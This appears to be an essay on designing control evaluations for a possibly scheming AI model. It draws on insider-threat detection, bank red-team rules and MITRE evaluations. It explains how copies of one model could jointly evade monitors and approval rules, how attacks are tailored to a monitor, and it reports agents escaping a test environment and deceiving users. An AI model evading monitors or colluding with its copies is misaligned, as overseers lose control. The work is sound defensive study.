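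Such data can make a detector look better than it is. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) object in *Facade* that the artificial employees are too predictable. Real employees change projects, help other teams and open files for reasons that no random generator would produce, and each of these can cause a false alarm. A detector that has only been run on artificial data may raise far more alarms in a real office.

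Google has used the researchers' own system, Facade, to look for insider threats since 2018. To test it, the researchers mixed a range of realistic simulated insider attacks into the real activity of a company with over 100,000 employees. This is a better design than simulating the ordinary activity too, because the false alarms come from real work.

Facade compares who is acting with what they are accessing. One part turns facts about an employee, such as role, team and recent meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database, using the people who have accessed it before. Facade is trained to make the two lists similar for combinations that occur in normal work, and the anomaly score is the distance between them. An engineer scores low for opening a colleague's design and high for opening an unrelated team's financial plan. The researchers had few real attacks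 to train on, so they used ordinary activity, with artificial mismatches as examples of suspicious behaviour.

For single events, the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.0003%. At 10 million events a day, that would mean about 30 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Kantchelian and colleagues accept that such a strict threshold lets more attacks through, but consider it necessary to keep the number of alerts manageable.

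Researchers have continued to build artificial workplaces, partly because few have access to a company like Google. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) simulates an organisation in which the researchers know who did what, and includes attacks that a detector can find only by noticing an absence, such as no activity after a login. Of its 2,904 records, 96.4% are noise, so about one in 28 matters. That may be a good test of reasoning, but by this measure the culprit in the Carnegie Mellon data was several hundred times harder to find.

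Operators of the billing model could copy Google's design fairly easily. They would insert invented harmful actions at a low rate into logs of the model's real work, then count how many of these the monitor caught and how many legitimate actions it flagged. But Facade assumes that the overwhelming majority of past activity is harmless, which might not be true here. The assumption is reasonable for 100,000 employees with different motives. If a single scheming model has done all the billing from the beginning, its misconduct could already be part of the activity the monitor was trained to treat as normal.

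### One worker, many copies

The most important difference between a model and a human insider is that many copies of the same model, with the same dispositions, can work at once. Facade discards a suspicious event if several people with similar jobs did something similar, because they probably had a common business reason. The Facade paper (Kantchelian et al.) notes that this is safe only if compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. Fifty copies of a billing model could all make the same harmful change for the same bad reason, and a filter like Facade's would then discard the strongest evidence against them.

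A rule that requires two approvals has the same weakness. Suppose one clerk in 100 is dishonest, and a company picks two clerks independently to approve each payment. The chance that both are dishonest is one in 10,000. If the company instead uses two copies of a model that has a one-in-100 chance of scheming, the chance that both are scheming is still about one in 100. Nadella's principle that no model should verify its own work should therefore extend to copies of the same model, and perhaps to closely related models.

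Shared dispositions also help the people running the tests, because a test of one copy is evidence about all of them, while vetting one employee reveals little about the next. If one copy does something alarming, the operators have reason to review the work of every other copy, though it would be unfair to treat an employee's colleagues that way.

Volume also changes the test. Fifty copies that each take 2,000 actions a day produce 100,000 actions, and reviewers who can examine 200 of these see one in 500. A human insider at a keyboard could not work at this rate, and defenders who take weeks to respond, as in the federal assessment, would be far too late. But repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances. If a monitor independently catches only 10% of harmful actions, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. On average, though, nine succeed before the first one is caught,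 which might be tolerable if they are wrong invoices but not if they are thefts of customer databases. If all 50 copies act in the same minute, about 45 of the actions succeed before anyone can respond to an alarm.

The standard response to an intruder is also unsuitable for the billing model. Microsoft (2019) describes the aim under an assumed breach as detecting the adversary quickly and evicting it from the network. Unlike evicting an intruder, evicting the billing model deprives the company of work it needs. Replacing the model with another copy doesn't help, because the copy would be equally suspect.

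Human insiders sometimes cause the same difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues' memo includes the case of San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. Dismissing him would not by itself have restored that control. An organisation that depends on one worker for an essential job may find that acting on its suspicions would do it too much harm.

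How useful an emergency shutdown is depends on how well the company can manage without the model. The operators can also prepare milder responses, such as pausing one session, removing some permissions, sending all the model's changes to a person, or moving the work to a different model. A control evaluation should try these too and measure how much each one disrupts the company's work. The person on duty can act on weak evidence if the company can go without the model for a day. But if invoices stop within an hour, that person will want to be sure first, and a scheming model would benefit from the delay.

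Operators have a great advantage over anyone investigating a person, because they control what the model sees and can replay it. Suppose the model proposes a suspicious change on a day when the usual reviewer is away. The operators can restore everything the model had received up to that point and run the same task 100 times, then run it 100 more times with only the line about the reviewer's absence changed. If the suspicious change appears 30 times with the reviewer away and twice with the reviewer present, the model's behaviour probably depends on whether the reviewer is there.

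Replays also avoid a limitation of exercises that depend on surprise. Once the two sides have compared records, the defenders know the attack, so the organisation can't surprise them with it again. The model's half of a control evaluation can be repeated without this problem. However, a model's output varies by chance, so one replay proves little, and the operators also need recordings of what the model's tools returned. It is still unclear how faithfully anyone, including the model itself, can play a scheming model.

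### What the comparison leaves out

These differences make it hard to accept Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models and people may cause the same kinds of damage, but the tests and responses differ. Some of the human measures that the memo proposes to adapt, such as continuous vetting of staff with security clearance, use information about a person's life outside work, including debts and foreign travel. Models have no equivalent information to check, and the threat of prison won't deter them.

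A further objection is that an AI without motivation might never cause harm by scheming. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this possibility by comparing a safety case called RobotCorp with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The safety case assumes that the AI is misaligned and argues that monitoring would detect any harmful action or that the organisation could recover from it. If the objection is right, some of the effort spent defending against a scheming AI is wasted, although most of the safeguards would still help against mistakes and outsiders' tricks.

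The same comparison revealed a gap that seems more serious for test design. The RobotCorp case leaves out the possibility that an AI might influence employees or make a malicious one more capable. People and AI systems can cause harm together, knowingly or not, and an outsider can manipulate either. A test that gives only the model a hostile role would miss all of these. For the billing company, the operators could add one run where a dishonest engineer approves whatever the model proposes, and another where an outsider plants misleading instructions in a customer's invoice. Security teams would call these different footholds, and the method allows a control evaluation to use them.

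Critics can also ask whether companies manage human insiders well enough to serve as a model. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, thinks organisations solved the problem for people generations ago by separating what someone can do from what they are authorised to do. Martin and Mercer (2025), who approach the question from personnel security in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that human insiders remain hard to understand and manage after decades of effort, though they think some of the methods will help with AI. CISA's findings favour Martin and Mercer's view. The federal organisation had the tools that Neely's argument calls for, including identity management and logs, and still failed to notice intruders using its own staff's accounts.

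It is also hard to keep treating a useful colleague as a suspect. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), published less than a year before Nadella's essay, predicted that successful organisations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat", even while warning that some AI agents might turn against their users. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a bank can trust its clerks and still count the cash. But the NSA warned in 2021 that administrators may tire of always assuming a breach, and that the benefits shrink or disappear if they stop. An engineer who has approved 5,000 harmless changes from the billing model may no longer be reading them closely, and a test with freshly briefed reviewers wouldn't reveal this.

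## What does purple teaming add, and what does it do to the score?

In purple teaming, the organisers deliberately brief the reviewers. A fresh briefing would spoil an assumed-breach exercise, which is meant to show how staff behave on an ordinary day. In a purple-team exercise, the red and blue teams go through an attack together, so the defenders can ask why an alert never fired and try a fix while the attackers are still there to test it. The defenders learn faster this way than from a written report, but their next score is harder to interpret because they now know the attacks.

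### Twelve weeks in secret

The most formal version of the practice is in the European Union's rules for testing banks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms that the authorities select must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. This is closer to adversary emulation than to ordinary penetration testing, because the testers attack a firm's live systems the way groups likely to target it would. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the details. It covers the most important banks and some exchanges, insurers and payment firms, but an authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

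The European Central Bank (ECB) also publishes a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks it supervises, only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding. TIBER-EU explains in more detail how to meet their requirements.

A small "control team" inside the bank manages the test, as the white team does in an assumed-breach exercise. Its name has nothing to do with AI control. An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three, one of which may involve an invented future threat. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team every week, while the defenders don't know a test is happening. The European Commission requires this secrecy because staff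 who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that one early block doesn't leave every later defence untested. Leg-ups also affect the score. If the bank lets the testers past a barrier they couldn't break, their later success reveals a weakness behind the barrier, but the barrier itself worked. The red team's report therefore has to list every leg-up.

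### When the defenders find out

Defenders may notice the attack before the 12 weeks are over, but a detection doesn't have to end the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests that the control team could pass the activity off as a local penetration test, or tell the attackers to pause until the defenders relax. It warns against the common mistake of resuming with the same methods the defenders have already caught.

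Sometimes the secret is beyond saving, or the defenders are about to disconnect an important system or have already called the police. The head of the control team can then suspend the test. As a last resort, and only if the authority agrees beforehand, the bank can continue with "limited purple teaming", which counts towards the 12 weeks. It has three forms:

- In catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers over a dedicated channel. If the testers confirm that it was theirs, the defenders release the account or machine that they had blocked, and the attack goes on.
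- In a war game, each side knows the other's goals, including which assets the attackers want to reach.
- In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams show together that an attack would work, often with dummy data or on a test system, because the real thing would be too risky.

A detection rate from any of these weeks should be labeled separately. During catch-and-release, the defenders know they are being tested, and during a war game they also know where to look. A proof of concept can show that a weakness exists, but not whether anyone would notice an attacker using it. The regulation requires the bank's final summary to mention any purple teaming during the test and the conditions that led to it, so readers can at least keep those weeks separate.

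### Reports, replay and repair

When the covert test ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The main deadlines for the whole process are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The bank submits its initial plan | 3 months after the authority's notification |
| The bank submits the scope of the test | 6 months after the authority's notification |
| Covert test | Lasts at least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | 4 weeks after the covert test ends |
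| Blue team's report | 10 weeks after the covert test ends |
| Replay of the attack | 10 weeks after the covert test ends |
| Joint purple-team exercise | 10 weeks after the covert test ends |
| Summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that the two reports are complete |

All these steps are binding. The regulation sets the ten-week limit for the replay, then requires the joint exercise without repeating the limit. The ECB's guidance applies the limit to both the replay and the joint exercise.

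The red team's report lists the goals the testers reached and missed, the routes and techniques that worked or failed, and the causes of each success. The blue team then matches every attack step with its own detections and log entries. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for the defenders to explain each step they missed. For example, a machine may have logged the attack but not been connected to the central monitoring. Defenders can reject the testers' findings if they give reasons.

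The defenders write their report with the attackers' timeline in front of them, so they can easily find suspicious log entries that nobody noticed at the time. Finding these entries is useful for repairs but doesn't count as detection. The ECB therefore asks for evidence such as the number and creation time of an incident ticket, which can show that someone noticed the attack while it was happening.

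In the replay, the two teams go through the timeline step by step. The joint exercise then covers what the test left open. The teams can repeat an attack on the live systems, try a variant or a different target, or discuss a scenario around a table, which lets senior managers take part. The ECB suggests repeating attacks that left no log entry, were logged but not detected, raised alerts that nobody handled properly, or succeeded despite a response. These stages are much the same as those in the earlier example of 100 test actions, and a purple-team session is a quick way to find out why attacks get through at each one.

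Variants matter more for measurement, because they show whether a repair works beyond the attack that prompted it. But the binding rules require only an exercise on topics the two teams choose, based on the vulnerabilities they found and, where relevant, on issues they couldn't test. A bank can comply without testing a repaired defence against an attack its defenders haven't seen.

For each shortcoming, the remediation plan lists the cause, a proposed repair, an expected completion date and who is responsible. It also covers the risks of leaving the problem alone and, where relevant, of the repair itself. The regulation sets a deadline for the plan, but the bank proposes the dates for the repairs. At the end, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) rules out a "pass or fail" result and describes the tests as snapshots, not comprehensive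 assessments. This is sensible, because the second half of the process is mostly training.

Anyone who still wants to compare the bank's detection before and after needs to know what the defenders changed in between. In its guidance, the ECB asks the blue team to list changes to firewall and detection rules made during or after the covert test. The regulation's list of required contents doesn't include these changes.

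### A second attempt at the same attack

In MITRE's product evaluations, these changes do enter the score. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the 2024 round, in which vendors faced the attacks, then had a day to change their products and try again. They could add detection rules, collect more data or alter what the product displayed. MITRE labels any detection that depends on such a change "configuration change".

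Changes made before a rerun differ in how strongly they suggest rehearsal. *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, by the security vendor CyCraft, describes cases in which the product had already recorded the attack but didn't show the data on screen. A rerun with a different display reveals data the product was already collecting. A new detection rule is stronger evidence of rehearsal, because the vendor writes it after learning which attack the product missed.

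The label is easy to lose when someone adds up the results. Shen and colleagues point out that in MITRE's summary measures, a product that needed a change for every detection would score the same as one that needed none. They propose a separate score:

quality = visible substeps without a delay or configuration change ÷ all visible substeps

If a product detects 90 of 100 substeps, but 18 of those only late or after a change, its quality is 72/90, or 80%. This measure is an improvement, but it counts a slow alert and a rewritten rule as the same fault, and it leaves out the ten substeps the product missed.

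A simpler solution is to publish the result with and without the changes. Trend Micro's *Getting ATT&CK By A Cozy Bear* does this for the company's own product in the round that imitated the hacking group APT29. The product detected 91.79% of the 134 substeps overall (123) and 91.04% without configuration changes (122), so rehearsal can explain only one detection. Other products may have depended on it more. In the following round, according to CyCraft, 24 of the 29 vendors had configuration changes and delayed detections, though that count doesn't show how many detections were involved.

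Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* argues that detections from a second attempt are useful only as information, because a real security team can't retry the same attack step. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, but its argument is reasonable for an intrusion in progress. A new rule could still catch the next intruder who uses the same method. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the evaluations "a collaborative experience" and says that they produce no scores or rankings. By that description, a rerun is a form of purple teaming, and it shows that the vendor could close a gap within a day. The results become misleading when an advertisement combines detections from both attempts and presents the total as a detection rate.

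A rerun should also include ordinary activity. Otherwise a vendor could catch the missed attack with a rule that flags everything resembling it. Forrester reports that MITRE added background noise and counted false positives in the 2024 round, which makes it harder for vendors to rely on such a rule.

### Ninety per cent or sixty?

Suppose the testers at the billing company write 200 harmful actions and divide them at random into two sets of 100. They go through the first set with the engineers who maintain the monitor, and keep the second set secret. It contains variants of the same kinds of action, with different details. After the engineers have repaired the monitor, the testers run both sets against a saved copy of the old monitor and against the new one:

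| | Old monitor | New monitor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed attacks | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Unseen variants | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Only a quarter of the gain carries over to attacks that the engineers haven't seen. The other 30 points come from repairs that fit the rehearsed examples too closely. If one rehearsed attack changed a tax rate, for instance, the engineers may have added a check for tax rates but not for discounts.

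The 90% is still useful, because it shows that the repairs work on the attacks they were designed for. How well it predicts future detection depends on how many future attacks are repeats. If a share s of them repeat rehearsed attacks and the rest resemble the unseen variants, then

expected detection = 0.9s + 0.6(1 − s)

The monitor would catch 75% with s at one half and 63% with s at one tenth. An opponent who knows which attacks the company has rehearsed can avoid them all, which makes s zero and lowers the catch rate to 60%. The actual rate may be even lower, because the opponent could also work out which variants the monitor tends to miss.

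The company should therefore hold back some tests and base any claim about new attacks on those alone. The testers should divide the attacks at random before anyone sees them, because if they kept the hardest ones for the secret set, a gap would appear even without rehearsal. They should also run the secret set only after the repairs, as in this example. If they ran it earlier to get a starting score, the attacks would leave traces in the logs that the engineers study.

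Variants are a fairly easy test, so the company should also hold back some entirely different kinds of attack. Even a change in procedure can defeat a defence, as MITRE's results for Archive Collected Data showed.

A held-back test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once the engineers learn which attacks the monitor missed, those attacks belong with the rehearsed ones. Telling the engineers only the total score is safer, but if they build 20 versions of the monitor and keep whichever does best on the held-back attacks, its score will still partly reflect luck. The testers need a steady supply of new attacks, and they can move the old ones to the regression tests.

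The main objection to holding tests back is that it hides known weaknesses from the people who could repair them. That is hard to defend when a weakness is serious. The ECB allows a bank to start repairing a critical vulnerability during a covert test, as long as the repair disturbs the test as little as possible. The billing company could make the same exception by telling the engineers about a serious weakness at once and writing a replacement test.

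### Rehearsed reviewers

The company can restore an old version of its monitor after a purple-team session, but it can't make reviewers forget what they learned. For a while they will recognise the attacks and expect a test. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of rehearsed attacks and 60% of unseen variants. Suppose also that reviewers stop 90% of flagged actions during the week of the exercise, but only half in an ordinary week some months later. The same monitor and reviewers then stop 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rehearsed attacks during the exercise, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of unseen variants in the ordinary week.

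A test of the reviewers therefore needs unfamiliar attacks and an unannounced date. If the company has two similar review teams, it could train one and, some months later, send both the same new attacks. Someone would need to be ready to intercept any attacks the teams approve. The difference between the teams' results would give a rough estimate of the training's effect, provided the teams hadn't discussed the training. With only a few reviewers, one unusually careful person could account for most of the difference.

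Reviewers may also notice an alert and let the run continue. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff had decided they didn't need to stop the run, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

A better monitor doesn't improve this kind of decision, but people can practise it with little effort by discussing scenarios around a table. For example, the person on duty at the billing company might get an ambiguous alert on the day the invoices go out, and have to say whether to stop the model, whom to call and what further evidence would settle the matter. Some of the scenarios should be false alarms, or the participants will learn to stop the model every time. These discussions can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act,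 but finding out what the person on duty would really do requires a covert test.

### Who attacks, and who goes last

The EU rules keep attackers and defenders apart. The threat intelligence firm must come from outside the bank, and the staff it assigns to the test can't do defensive work for the bank at the same time. The large banks that the ECB supervises must always hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own employees but must hire outside testers for every third test.

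Companies that test generative AI are often less strict. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Most of the work concerned harmful content and security flaws, not scheming. In several organisations, the same people attacked a system, analysed the results and recommended repairs. This requires fewer staff and gets the findings to developers quickly. But one researcher warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for the flaws that the training suggests, and become less creative.

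Some testers also felt pressure to go easy on the defenders. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win. Another said the company's leaders ordered the attacks to stop after his team found a flaw the defenders couldn't repair. Eleven interviewees said testing began only after the developers had built the software, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

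This pressure can spoil a score as badly as rehearsal, because the detection rate also rises when the attackers stop trying. Holding tests back doesn't help if the people who write them are under the same pressure. Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews can't show how common the problem is, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. But the problem could arise wherever testers report to someone who wants the product released.

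Control evaluations generally keep the blue and red teams separate and have them take turns. The blue team designs the safeguards and then stops changing them. The red team studies the design and works out how the model playing the adversary should behave, and the evaluators measure the result. The blue team can then improve the safeguards, and the red team gets another turn.

The order matters because whoever goes last can adapt to the other side. In MITRE's reruns the defenders go last, so the result shows how well they can repair a known gap. If the red team goes last, the result shows how well the safeguards work against an opponent who has studied them. The 60% in the billing example lies between these cases, because the testers wrote the unseen variants before the engineers repaired the monitor. If the testers now studied the repaired monitor and wrote new attacks, it might catch fewer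 than 60%.

Under strict turn-taking, a blue team that receives only a score and a set of records has to guess what the attackers were thinking, and may fix the wrong thing. A purple-team session between rounds would let the defenders ask the attackers. The red team should then have another turn, with new attacks, before anyone reports a score.

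## Can an emulated adversary stand in for a scheming model?

Network testers can base new attacks on records of what intruders have done. By October 2026, according to MITRE, its ATT&CK knowledge base had entries on 182 hacking groups, 61 campaigns and 971 pieces of software. Nobody has a comparable record of scheming models, so the red team in a control evaluation has to invent its adversary, and a good score may mean only that the adversary was weak.

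### What models have done so far

A catalogue of scheming would be very short under either of the standards MITRE has described for ATT&CK. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* page, a technique qualifies only if real attackers have used it, which rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and behaviour known only from red-team exercises. MITRE describes a slightly looser standard in its answers to common questions. There, it also draws on published research into new techniques, since attackers often adopt these quickly, but the research has to resemble what attackers already do.

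Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but an incident can count as scheming-related if the model was only covert or only misaligned. The 698 could therefore include a model that openly ignored an instruction. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

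Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The count doesn't measure how often models misbehave, though, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unposted.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller list with more detail on each case. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 incidents in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

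Even records of human intruders are a skewed sample. MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CK Sightings* page warns of several biases in public incident reports. For example, new techniques get more attention than old ones, and organisations that publish a lot have more influence on the record. METR's list has both problems. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own capability tests, and its staff chose them as the most interesting after a quick review of a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 21 come from documents that one company, Anthropic, published about its models. That number probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others.

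The bias that matters most for scheming is that investigators can study only the incidents someone detects. When an intruder steals money or locks up a hospital's files, the victim notices, but a scheming model that succeeded in hiding might leave no incident to record. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

Some of the gaps exist because companies chose not to disclose incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, just after independent researchers published a report on it. The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after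 agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). A catalogue based on disclosures like these would grow whenever a company became more open, even if its models behaved no worse.

### Filling the gaps with insiders and experts

Companies' own incidents are still a good source of individual tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Security teams do the same when they turn a recent intrusion into a simulated attack. In both cases, the new test is limited because it covers a failure that somebody has already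 noticed.

Cases of human insiders can help testers choose targets by showing which jobs let one trusted worker do serious damage. Those jobs remain dangerous when a model does them. The cases are less useful for predicting how a model will behave, because it doesn't share an employee's motives or fears.

Expert reasoning is the only source for behaviour that nobody has seen. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine records with expert judgement when the records are good. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, started with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's other data on intrusions, and reduced these to seven typical kinds of attack. They then used incident data and interviews with experts to find the stages that took attackers the most effort, and chose tests for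 those stages. They could also weight techniques by how common they were in real attacks.

Control evaluators could follow the same steps, but they would have 44 or even 698 incidents instead of 12,000, and few of them would amount to scheming, so the experts would have to supply most of the content. Experts who design attacks for a model also tend to imagine what they would do in its position. Asking several groups with different backgrounds, such as fraud investigators and the engineers who run the system, should make the list depend less on one group's imagination, though its entries would still be conjectures.

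### A catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK, collects the tactics and techniques that attackers use against systems containing AI. It does not solve the problem of emulating a scheming model, because in a control evaluation the AI system is the suspected attacker rather than the target. In one ATLAS case, attackers fooled a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of more than $77 million (MITRE, 2023).

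ATLAS has grown quickly. According to MITRE, the September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and many of the new entries concerned AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 new or revised techniques and sub-techniques. The project also began writing attack scenarios that testers can run, starting with attempts to feed hidden instructions to a company's chatbot, and it plans to add them to Caldera. Breach-and-attack simulation will therefore cover more attacks on AI. It will show companies how well they protect their models from outsiders, but not how well they are protected from the models themselves.

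An outside attack can resemble scheming when the attacker takes control of a model. If a fraudster plants instructions in an invoice and the billing model obeys, the monitor must detect a harmful action by the company's own model, much as it would if the model were scheming. ATLAS can supply realistic tests for this case. But the fraudster knows far less about the company than the model does, so a monitor that catches the fraud might still miss a plan the model devised itself.

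The part of ATLAS most worth copying is its system for grading evidence. Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS accepts techniques that nobody has used in a real attack, and MITRE gives each technique one of three grades. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. A catalogue for AI control would need a fourth grade for conjecture, because even a "Feasible" technique must have been shown to work.

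Operators could then report their results by grade. In the earlier example, the billing model's operators tested 20 harmful actions and the monitor raised an alert for 12. The 60% might break down like this:

| Evidence for the action | Actions on the list | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A model has done it in real use | 3 | 3 |
| A model has done it in an experiment | 7 | 6 |
| Nobody has seen a model do it | 10 | 3 |

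The monitor does well on known behaviour but badly on behaviour the experts have only conjectured. That might mean the experts imagined unrealistically clever attacks, or that the engineers built the monitor around published incidents. The operators can't tell from the table which explanation is right, but they can see that half the behaviours on their list are guesses and that most of the monitor's failures are among them.

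### Opponents that respond

Even a well-chosen list of actions becomes a script once testers write it down. Running the same script before and after changing the defence makes the comparison fair, as in *COHORT*. If the opponent adapts, the comparison is no longer fair because the attack changes along with the defence.

Testers can get around the difficulty by crossing the two. They have the red team write one set of attacks after studying the old monitor and another after studying the new one, then run both sets against both monitors. The billing company might get these detection rates:

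| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written against the old monitor | 40% | 85% |
| Attacks written against the new monitor | 70% | 50% |

The top row shows the scripted result, a gain of 45 percentage points. Against an opponent that studies whatever monitor is in place, the old monitor would catch 40% of attacks and the new one 50%, a gain of only ten points. The bottom row also shows that the old monitor catches 70% of the attacks that the red team designed for the new one, so the engineers must have removed something useful when they replaced it. Running both monitors together might be better than either alone, but the red team would need to design new attacks against the pair to test this.

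*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) is the classic demonstration of how a scripted result can mislead. The detector it studied learned a program's normal behaviour and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. It easily caught an existing attack, but Wagner and Soto then worked out a version with a similarly harmful effect that the detector would have accepted as normal. Testing with only the original attack would have missed this weakness.

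The lesson applies to any defence that looks for departures from normal behaviour, because an attacker who knows what counts as normal can try to stay within it. Wagner and Soto assumed that their attacker knew this. They argued that a popular detector's workings are unlikely to stay secret, and that a program behaves much the same on different machines, so an attacker could study it elsewhere. The assumption is at least as reasonable for the billing model, which itself produces the normal behaviour every working day.

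They also noticed that defences shape attacks even when no one is studying a particular target. The attack script they had picked, more or less at random, already included a step to defeat one common safeguard, whether or not the target used it. Popularity can therefore make a detector less valuable. They recommended that anyone proposing a new detector test it on known attacks and also analyse how well it resists evasion.

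An opponent can adapt before an attack by studying the defence, as in Wagner and Soto's work, or during the attack by changing course when something blocks it. A script can include a few alternatives to try when it is blocked, but only ones that its writers thought of. Until recently, an opponent that improvised had to be a person, which made repeated tests expensive, but AI agents have made them much cheaper.

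### One model plays five hacking groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could imitate known attackers while improvising. It used five hacking groups that investigators have linked to governments: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (Russia), APT41 (China) and Lazarus (North Korea). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played all five, using instructions the researchers wrote from each group's ATT&CK entry.

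The agents attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. Another AI agent had 30 minutes to strengthen each network before the attack, then defended it in real time. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and a much smaller model in the other half. The five groups, two networks and two defenders made 20 combinations, each run once for about six hours.

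The outcome depended on the network. The attackers compromised the company network in all ten runs. On the other network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, if one counts a run in which the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. This pattern was the same across groups and defending models, although on the company network the smaller defender lost an average of 9.8 machines and the larger one 4.6.

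To measure fidelity, the researchers listed the ATT&CK techniques that each agent used and compared them with those on record for its group. Opus 4.6 drew up the lists from the logs, and a person checked them. Two measures matter here:

precision = techniques used that are on the group's record ÷ all techniques used

recall = techniques used that are on the group's record ÷ all techniques on the group's record

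The precision figures come from the company network, where the agents got far enough to use many techniques:

| Group | Techniques used | On the group's record | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Recall was far lower, with the agents using between 4% and 34% of their groups' recorded techniques, even after the researchers excluded those that the practice networks didn't allow. In the early stages, all 20 runs relied on the same basic techniques, whichever group the agent was playing. Differences appeared only later, and only on the company network. The agents also lacked some of the groups' best-known habits, such as building their own malware and covering their tracks.

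Balassone and colleagues write in their summary that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. That is hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and that the imitation is "too generic". The second conclusion fits the evidence better. An agent that takes only actions common to most groups can have perfect precision, because everything it does matches its assigned profile, without revealing much about that particular group.

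High precision is also weaker evidence that an agent is imitating its assigned group when the groups share many techniques. Suppose an agent playing one group uses 40 techniques, and 24 of them are on that group's record, giving a precision of 60%. If 22 of the 40 are on a second group's record, the agent scores 55% for a group it wasn't trying to imitate, and the instructions have made almost no difference. The published precision figures compare each agent only with its own group, so they can't rule this out. With one run per combination, the effect of the instructions also can't be separated from chance.

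The study is better evidence for using adaptive opponents. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers took over one of the defenders' own security tools, a technique that none of the groups' records describe. A script that followed those records would not have exposed the weakness.

This uniformity could mislead control evaluators. If they tell a model to play a patient schemer in one run and a reckless one in the next, they may be testing the model's usual habits twice. Evaluators should count the two as separate opponents only if the model's behaviour differs more between the two sets of instructions than between repeated runs with the same instructions. Using models from different developers would probably add more variety than rewriting the instructions. Balassone and colleagues used a single attacking model and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

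### Weaker, stronger or simply different

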